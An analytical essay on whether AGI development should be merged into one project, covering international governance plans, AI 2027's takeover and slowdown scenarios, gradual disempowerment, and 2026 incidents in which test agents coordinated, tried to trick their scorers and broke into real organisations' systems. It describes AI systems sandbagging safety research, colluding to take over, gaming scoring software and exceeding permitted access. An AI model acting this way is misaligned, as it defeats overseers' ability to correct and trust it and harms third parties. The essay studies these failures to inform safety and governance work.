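Xavier O'Rourke argued, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, that pooling compute might not speed up research, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and priorities. He said a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one, and a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. He also thought the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison, because private companies already have strong reasons to build AGI. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralising might slow research down, but said a large enough increase in compute could change her mind.

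Slower progress is a serious objection to the merger for people who want to beat China. But another reader considered it the best reason to centralise, because it would leave more time to solve alignment. Davidson accepted that the note had neglected this possibility, though he did not favour slowing research through bureaucracy, which would make safety work less competent too.

A single project would also be easier to stop. If its researchers found signs that a model was scheming, they could investigate without worrying that a Western competitor would overtake them, and the government would have to persuade only one set of managers to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's leaders prepare procedures for an emergency pause and plans for negotiating with adversaries. It also advises them to remain open to giving up on building AGI quickly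 if they find compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely.

### An international project

In January 2026 Forethought published several research notes on an AGI project that a group of countries would run together. The notes address the worry that if AI improved quickly enough after AGI was built, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for putting several democratic governments in charge, so that the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

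It also favours temporary rules, because people could design a better system later with the help of advanced AI. Each country should have a fixed share of the vote, since a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the model or attack the data centres.

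Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen.

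The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, enough to win ordinary decisions by itself. The other founders would hold 15% between them, 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these decisions, the United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders. Forethought argues that limiting the other countries' influence to a few important decisions would make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the United States.

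The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, but it does not mention the separate agreement of the founders. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make even major decisions alone.

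The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders consented. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

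An international project might be safer for its members than an American one but more dangerous for everyone else. Forethought notes that outside countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would have less power over a coalition that included most advanced economies and the whole chip supply chain. More governments could also mean slower decisions and more people who might leak secrets.

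A project that included both the United States and China would directly address the race between them. In the discussion of the 2024 note, Davidson thought the case for this was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree.

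Forethought tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, but it no longer plans to pursue this research. The plan's author has become more hesitant because AI may improve itself less explosively than they once expected, and because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Either would reduce the need for a monopoly that can slow down at the crucial moment.

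### Misuse by people and takeover by AI

The debate about a single project often combines two dangers. People could misuse a monopoly on AGI, for example to set up a dictatorship, or a misaligned system could take over the monopoly's computing power and influence for its own ends. These dangers differ in whether the AI obeys the people in charge, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accordingly list misuse of aligned AGI and takeover by misaligned AGI as separate catastrophic risks.

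Safeguards against one may do little about the other.

| Safeguard | Against people who misuse the monopoly | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Votes shared among governments | Stop one government from changing the AI's goals alone | Do little if the AI ignores its instructions |
| Weights divided among countries | Stop one country from seizing the stored model | Do not restrain copies that are already running |
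| Shutdown switches in several countries | Let other members stop one that seizes the data centres | Work if people notice in time and no copy has escaped |
| Many companies selling versions of one model | Spread access and income more widely | May spread a flaw in the original model to every version |
| Outside tests for hidden goals | Can reveal secret loyalties | Can reveal goals that nobody intended |

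Of these, only outside testing works in much the same way against both dangers, and it is harder to arrange when no other organisation has comparable models or expertise.

Whether someone should want a single project depends largely on how they weigh the risk of AI takeover against the risk that people misuse AI. Suppose that, if AI obeys its owners, the chance of disastrous misuse is 20% with a single project and 5% with several. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% with several projects faces a total risk of 14.5%. A single project would be worse even if it prevented every takeover, because the risk of misuse alone would be 20%. If they instead put the chance of a takeover at 50% with several projects, the total risk is 52.5%, and a single project would be safer if it reduced the chance of a takeover to less than about 41%.

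Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain why their conclusion rests mainly on concentration of power. When a reader pointed this out, Hadshar answered that centralising might not be the right choice even if the risk were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely.

Some people who are far more worried about takeover agree with her. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that considers loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team compared a US national project with lightly regulated private development and rated the risk of losing control as high in both. The team expected a national project to reduce misuse by outsiders such as terrorists, but to increase the risks of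 war and of a lasting authoritarian regime. The project would remove competition between American companies, but it would still be racing other countries to superintelligence. It could therefore leave one system with no Western rival to check it, while failing to provide the extra time for safety work that was supposed to justify the merger.

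## Two takeover scenarios and what a merger would change in each

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is one of the most widely read scenarios of an AI takeover and has two endings. In one, the US government merges American developers by moving most of the rival companies' compute to the leading developer, and people stay in control. In the other, there is no such merger, and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone. Most of the decisive steps in the better ending come before the merger, so the merger itself may not be what saves people.

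Other researchers describe a future in which people gradually lose influence as companies and governments hand over decisions to AI, without any AI seizing power. The same merger would do much less to prevent that, because it would end competition among the companies that build AI but not among the organisations that use it.

*AI 2027* is a story about what might happen, not evidence that it will. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It compares predicting its later events, in which AI systems outthink people, to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were still worth having. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen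 is about 11%. The scenario is more useful for working out which steps an outcome depends on than for predicting the outcome.

### The story up to the vote

The leading developer in the story is OpenBrain, an invented American company whose US rivals start three to nine months behind. China has merged most of its AI research into a single project under another invented company, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together, the copies make a year's progress on algorithms every week.

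Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain's rules, and it deliberately does badly at the small part of safety research that might expose it. In tests, adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some of this research, which suggests it has been holding back. Tools that examine its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover suspiciously often.

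This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to oversee the company. The story then splits over the committee's vote, which is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the takeover ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would switch the outcome.

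### The takeover ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 many of the most powerful people in the US government rely on Agent-5 for advice. It avoids dramatic action, since people could probably still switch it off. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the US refuses because it is winning.

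OpenBrain's American competitors do nothing to stop Agent-5 because they are too far behind. In July 2027 their new models are only approaching what OpenBrain achieved in January, and by then AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times as fast. A country can therefore have several frontier developers but only one with a system strong enough to affect the outcome.

DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, is the only AI that understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It is also misaligned, and it agrees to cooperate with Agent-5 against people rather than warn anyone. Each system tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries respond by giving AI more control.

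In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons.

The story therefore begins with two systems but ends with a takeover by a single system. China's AI was independent of OpenBrain's AI and capable enough to expose it, but gained more by making a deal with it.

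### The slowdown ending

After voting to slow down, the committee cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and question each one about its research. The copies tell contradictory lies, which finally persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

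OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in ordinary English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its reasoning and would notice if it started plotting. It is also much less capable than Agent-4, making AI research about 20 times as fast instead of 70, so OpenBrain begins to lose its lead over DeepCent.

The merger does not happen until November 2027. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept token payments and do not sue. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow the government to centralise AGI development.

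| Who has the compute | Share of world total before the merger | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US owners | 50% | 20% |
| DeepCent | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 20% |

The remaining American chips stay outside because they are in small clusters, do critical work or are too hard to secure.

Hundreds more safety researchers join the project. They train one misaligned model after another, read each one's reasoning to see what went wrong, and change the training method. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Its successor helps design Safer-4, which is superintelligent by April.

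DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It chooses a quick alignment method that only seems to work. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a peace treaty.

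The two systems agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will have the rest. In exchange for a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. They design a Consensus-1 here too, this time to enforce a bargain between an aligned system and a misaligned one. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the two systems have planned for years brings elections to China.

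### What the merger bought

The merger's main benefit is compute, which increases from twice as much as DeepCent's to five times as much. By February 2028 this has helped OpenBrain regain the lead, with AI making its research 200 times as fast and DeepCent's 150 times as fast. But American cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by 40%, so the merger is only part of the reason.

The extra compute might not be enough by itself. Gan assumes that quadrupling a developer's research compute only doubles its pace. On that assumption, OpenBrain's 2.5-fold increase would make it about 60% faster. With Safer-1, OpenBrain would still be less than half as fast as with Agent-4. It can make up the difference only by quickly building better models that are also safe.

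The merger also brings in staff, but the researchers who expose Agent-4 arrive earlier, at OpenBrain's invitation. A company could invite outside researchers today without buying a rival.

Even with the merger, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, only about four months later than in the takeover ending (December 2027). When some staff ask for more time to check Safer-4, OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close. Safer-4 happens to be aligned in the story, but the researchers cannot tell, because AI systems wrote most of the tests.

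The ending depends on several other things going right. The evidence against Agent-4 has to become clear while people can still shut it down, and the rival companies have to cooperate. Alignment has to be easy enough that researchers can get from Safer-1 to Safer-2 in about two months. The American lead has to be large enough that China neither wins the race nor starts a war, though it seriously considers one.

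The people in charge must not seize power for themselves either. After the merger, the committee includes five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, and some of them are tempted to make the AI secretly loyal to a small group. They hold back partly because they don't trust their allies, and partly because researchers who can read an AI's reasoning could spot a hidden loyalty. Every member can also see the records of everyone's conversations with the AI. Combining companies doesn't automatically create most of these safeguards, and it makes the committee more powerful.

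### The same merger at another time

The White House first considers the transfer in August 2027 as a way to protect the American lead over China. At that point, nobody has discovered that Agent-4 is misaligned. The table compares the transfer in the story with three alternatives, whose effects are inferences from the story's assumptions.

| When the transfer happens | System that gains the compute | Likely effect |
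|---|---|---|
| August 2027, to beat China | Agent-3, then Agent-4 | Agent-4 arrives sooner and has more compute |
| October 2027, after a vote to keep using Agent-4 | Agent-4, which is already scheming | Agent-5 arrives sooner and has to offer DeepCent-2 less |
| November 2027, after Agent-4's shutdown, as in the story | Safer-1, which is misaligned but readable | OpenBrain regains its lead and builds an aligned system |
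| Never, although OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 | None | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and is under more pressure to cut corners |

In both scenarios, the merger strengthens whatever system the surviving developer is using. This helps if the system is aligned, or if its developers can see what is wrong with it and are willing to fix it. If the system is successfully hiding its goals, the merger more than doubles its compute and closes the other American companies that might have caught up and examined it.

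A transfer in August would probably be the easiest to justify politically, because officials could present it as a way to beat China. It would also be one of the most dangerous. To get the benefits in the slowdown ending, a government would have to investigate the leading system before giving it anyone else's compute.

Another limit is that a merger within one country doesn't end the race with other countries. After China's merger, DeepCent has no domestic competitor in either ending, but its AI is misaligned in both because the company is still racing the United States.

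### What the scenario's authors recommend now

The authors thought slowing down was better than racing, but they did not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation or endorse many of the choices people make in either ending. Their 2026 work sets out what they would prefer, which relies on having several developers.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation instead of a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the existing companies keep training models, but under a limit that both countries raise together. AI systems from different companies and countries also monitor one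 another. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, five companies whose systems could have done this were closed down.

Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible". He wants companies to publish their research so that others can catch up with the leaders. This is almost the opposite of using a merger to extend one company's lead.

He also thinks that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. If he is right, the slowdown ending is much too optimistic about what a four-month delay could achieve, and a merger that only restored a lead of a few months would not provide enough time. He is not confident in the new plan either, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

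The authors now worry more that this could happen soon. Their forecasts moved later during 2025 but have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules for the United States alone that would bind every frontier company without merging them. It estimates that, in the three-company example that Gan's model starts from, limiting the risk each company may take would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. These figures are judgements, like the dates in *AI 2027*, but they show that the group can now describe a safer path without a merger.

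A reader of the announcement for *AI 2040* objected that the government might take over the companies anyway. The reader thought the government already had the legal powers to do so, that a takeover would appeal to voters who dislike AI companies, and that a government that believed in superintelligence would hardly leave it in private hands. *AI 2027* describes such a government, so the arrangement the authors prefer, with several developers, may not last through the crisis they expect.

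### Losing control with no AI in charge

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which includes several stories of AI causing human extinction without any single person or system being responsible. The best known, the "production web", begins with ordinary business decisions.

Companies buy AI tools to help their managers. The tools turn out to be good enough to do most of the managers' work, and companies that let them do it make decisions faster and earn more. Other companies copy them or lose customers, so the world can end up without human managers even if nobody wants that.

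The automated companies then trade more and more with one another, because companies run by people are slow to deal with. Some supply raw materials, while others make machines or generate electricity, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the group. The owners still receive reports, but can't follow the business well enough to know whether it is serving them. Governments are reluctant to interfere while the group makes cheap, useful products, and a country that restricts it risks falling behind its neighbours.

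The companies keep expanding production and eventually use up or pollute things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and air. By the time people agree that they must stop the web, they depend on it too heavily to do so.

Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers and the process continues. Shutting down one misaligned AI would also have limited effect, since another company would soon use a different AI to do the same work.

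Critics reply that an AI loyal to its company's shareholders could automate everything, trade with the web and reinvest as much as its competitors while still keeping the wealth for people, so competition would not force it to harm its owners. This is a strong objection to the idea that automation must lead to extinction. But a loyal AI would protect only shareholders, and only if they could tell whether it was really loyal. Companies with loyal AIs could also still damage things that nobody owns, such as clean air.

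*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that the economy, culture and governments have served people partly because they needed them. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and writers need readers. People can therefore pressure these institutions by striking, shopping elsewhere or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting. As AI replaces people, they lose much of this power, even if they survive and keep all their formal rights.

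If a government gets most of its income from taxes on wages, treating workers badly hurts the economy and therefore its own budget. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes instead, the government would have more reason to listen to them than to the public. If AI also did the work of police officers and soldiers, the government would no longer need people who might refuse an order.

When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying for laws that let them automate more. AI systems can produce most of the news and entertainment, which affects what voters want. People might object to each change but have less power to stop the next, even if no AI hides its goals or plans a takeover.

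Something similar could happen after the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. By 2029 in that ending, people can see that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies. Many live on a basic income and ask a superintelligent adviser what to do with their lives, while a small group controls the AI. The ending is happy because the AI is aligned and the people in charge are fairly generous. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the public would have little power to resist if that group became less generous.

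Slower progress protects less against this gradual loss of control than against a sudden takeover. Extra months can help researchers catch an AI that is hiding its goals, but companies still have a reason to automate during those months because their competitors are doing so. If AI improves slowly enough for people to prevent a takeover by a single system, losing control through competition could become the greater danger.

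### Competition among builders and among users

Suppose three developers sell AI to 30 banks. A bank that has a person approve each loan takes two days to answer a customer, while a bank that leaves the decision to AI takes a minute. The slower bank loses customers until it automates too. If the three developers merge, the 30 banks still compete in the same way.

The merger might slow automation by reducing the pressure to release better models. Banks might then wait another year for an AI that can approve complicated loans, which would give governments time to write rules. Economic models that show a benefit from having fewer developers mainly measure this kind of change among developers.

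A single developer could also charge more. If a loan officer costs a bank $100,000 a year, competition might bring the price of an equivalent AI down to $10,000, while a monopoly might charge $80,000. Fewer banks would automate small or difficult tasks at the higher price. But most would still replace the loan officer, because the monopoly would lose the sale if it charged more than a loan officer costs. The merger would mainly change how the bank and the developer divided the savings.

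Armies are even less likely to hold back. In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, American commanders dislike taking people out of military decisions, but do it because they fear China's weapons. Merging every American developer would not remove that fear, and might make China more afraid of American weapons.

A merger could also turn a gradual loss of control into a sudden one. If all 30 banks came to use one model and it had a hidden goal, its copies might act together, and no other supplier's AI would be available to replace them. A single system would then control all the decisions that the banks had handed over one by one.

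### Could a sole supplier set limits for everyone?

A defender of the merger could answer that a single developer would be able to restrict every user at once. It could refuse to let its AI approve large loans, dismiss staff or control weapons without a person's consent. Suppose such a rule reduces a bank's profits by 2%. Banks would switch to the other two developers if only one of three imposed it, but with a single developer, every bank would bear the same cost and none would lose customers to another.

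This is the best argument for using a merger to prevent a gradual loss of control. It would solve the problem that users put themselves at a disadvantage if they alone are careful, and the developer could act faster than a legislature. A single company could also see how automation was changing many industries, which individual banks or manufacturers could not.

But the sole supplier would earn more when its customers handed over more decisions, so it would have a financial reason to keep the limits weak. To set strict limits, it would have to care more about human control than about much of its income. Its owners, having paid for a monopoly, might also object to turning away business.

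The limits would work only if users had no good alternative to the supplier's models. Banks could switch to foreign models, or to models whose weights anyone can download, unless those were much less capable. Governments could also demand exceptions for their armies, and the limits would then restrict ordinary businesses but not military competition, which is the most dangerous kind.

Requiring a person's approval might not preserve much control. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for its most important decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. A loan officer with ten seconds to check each decision is in a similar position to those officials. To keep people in control, the supplier would have to ensure they had enough time, knowledge and freedom to say no, which would cost its customers far more than adding an approval button.

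The supplier would also have to stay under human control. OpenBrain's managers gradually let Agent-4 and Agent-5 run much of their company because the systems were so useful. If the sole supplier did the same, an AI would decide how much control every other organisation kept. With several suppliers, users could at least leave one that had lost control of its systems.

A government could instead require the same human approval from every bank, whichever AI it used. This would remove the disadvantage of being careful without giving one company a monopoly. A law would be slower to write and harder to enforce, and inspectors could check one supplier more easily than three. Neither a law nor a sole supplier whose customers were all in one country could stop foreign competitors from automating faster.

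## Whether separate developers provide independent checks

A common argument against merging AI developers is that one company's aligned system could expose or resist another company's misaligned one. *AI 2027* describes one way this could fail, in which China's AI understands what its American rival is planning but makes a deal with it. Some real evidence of how well developers check each other comes from 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

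These models were trying to pass tests of their hacking skills, not to take over, but the incidents show who noticed when the models went too far and how long it took. OpenAI's incident also added to calls for a joint slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### A many-agent failure inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face that led California to sue OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and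 collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety.

Most of the agents that looked for help had a task they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The stuck agents looked for ways to trick the software that scored them, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

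The agents also organised themselves. One sent about a tenth of all work assignments made while it was active. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers.

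A failure at one developer can therefore already involve hundreds of agents. Running so many copies gave OpenAI no extra protection, because copies of the same model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Using two models did not help much either. The research model drove most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined it. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal service.

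One company developed all of these models, trained them in similar ways and ran them on the same infrastructure. The incident shows that a developer can't rely on its own models to restrain one another, but it leaves open whether a model from Anthropic or Google would have joined the attack or reported it.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
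| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity around the same time |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a shared service offline after the agents crash it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its tests, and agents create a new message board |
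| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and staff connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until a week after the attack, ten weeks after the first message. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff saw several of them, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how important the message board was. Not For Private Gain points out that the company also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did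 not run it on these tests.

No rival developer noticed the attack. Hugging Face found it first, with help from AI that sorts security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of days.

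Hugging Face's investigation of OpenAI's agents is the best evidence from 2026 that having several developers helps. If OpenAI had been the only source of capable models, Hugging Face would have had to use an OpenAI model, which might have refused. But the help came from a developer behind the frontier, so a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would not have removed it. Hugging Face needed a capable model that its maker could not withhold, and a second American company with similar filters would not have provided one.

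People outside OpenAI also discovered some of its other incidents. According to Willison, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and, in May, had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and also found activity by OpenAI's agents.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

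Anthropic looked for similar problems because OpenAI had disclosed the attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and did not find another of similar severity.

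| Developer | What its models did | Cause the company gave | How the incident became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own test | Attacked Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then took responsibility |
| OpenAI, outside test | Broke into a real website | Internet access left on by mistake, and an invented name that matched a real one | OpenAI disclosed it in August |
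| Anthropic | Gained unauthorised access to several organisations' systems | At first, mainly a testing mistake; later, also reckless behaviour and biased reasoning | Anthropic disclosed it after its own review |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness in an outside service | Internet access left on by mistake | The press reported it, and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | Internet access left on by mistake | The press reported it, and Google confirmed it |

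The testing company Irregular worked on the outside tests at all four developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) connected it to the incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI in early August, before Google confirmed its own incident. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake in Irregular's setup. It told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full review.

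Google was slower to tell the public. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered the three companies' systems in May. Google learned of this at the end of July but did not think it needed to disclose it, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google explained that the models had done no harm and had stopped once they determined that the companies were real.

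### A shared testing mistake

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the company's own account of the mistake. Irregular had designed a test in which a model helps a dishonest employee at an invented company. It did not know that the invented company's name matched a real web address. The test also gave models internet access, so a few attacked the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that most leading models could easily have broken into the site.

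Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, but that cannot fully explain them, because Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios and affected different organisations. All three did happen in Irregular's environments, and each time Anthropic had wrongly told its model that it had no internet access.

All four developers hired the same contractor, which made the same kind of mistake for each of them, so the incidents are not evidence that the developers failed independently. Developers that share a tester can all miss the problems it misses, however many developers there are. A merger would not change this, but hiring different testers would.

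### Similar behaviour in different companies' models

The testing mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain their actions there. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It changed its mind in September, when it published a more detailed assessment. It now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

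Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran it from points in the same task, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

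Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal Anthropic model stopped when it realised that its target was real, as Google says Gemini did. But when Anthropic reran parts of that task, the model usually continued the attack. Google's three cases are also too few to show that Gemini is reliably more careful.

A better comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In late July it deliberately gave models internet access during two hacking challenges. Willison quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unauthorised action across 122 attempts, including some against real people and organisations. Most instances involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes this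 test from the earlier ones because the internet access was intentional.

Models from two competing developers overstepped their instructions in the same test, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the models. The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so ordinary users should see this behaviour much less often.

The developers' explanations suggest that the incidents may share a cause. In OpenAI's incident, the agents that misbehaved were mostly stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded the models in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model began to attack real systems after it failed to reach its invented target. Both companies reward models for succeeding at difficult tasks, some of which turn out to have no honest solution. This could make models from both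 companies reckless without any contact between them.

The most likely explanation is that Irregular's mistake gave models from four companies the same opportunity, and similar training made some of them more likely to take it. This is a mild form of correlated failure. The models did not appear to share any larger goal. Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single agent pursuing its assigned task without coordinating with others. Nobody has reported cooperation between models from different developers in these attacks.

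### Measuring shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a job-applicant screening task. On one of the test sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, three of them wrong, random mistakes would match only about a third of the time.

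Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, had more mistakes in common. But the most accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them in different ways. Separate developers may therefore provide less variety as their models improve.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined what this means for AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Two very accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues corrected for this. In simplified form, their measure is:

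similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity score is about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

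Goel and colleagues found that models asked to judge other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Across more than 100 models, they also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. These findings weaken the case for using a rival's AI as a check. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would both miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones.

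### Why shared mistakes reveal little about goals

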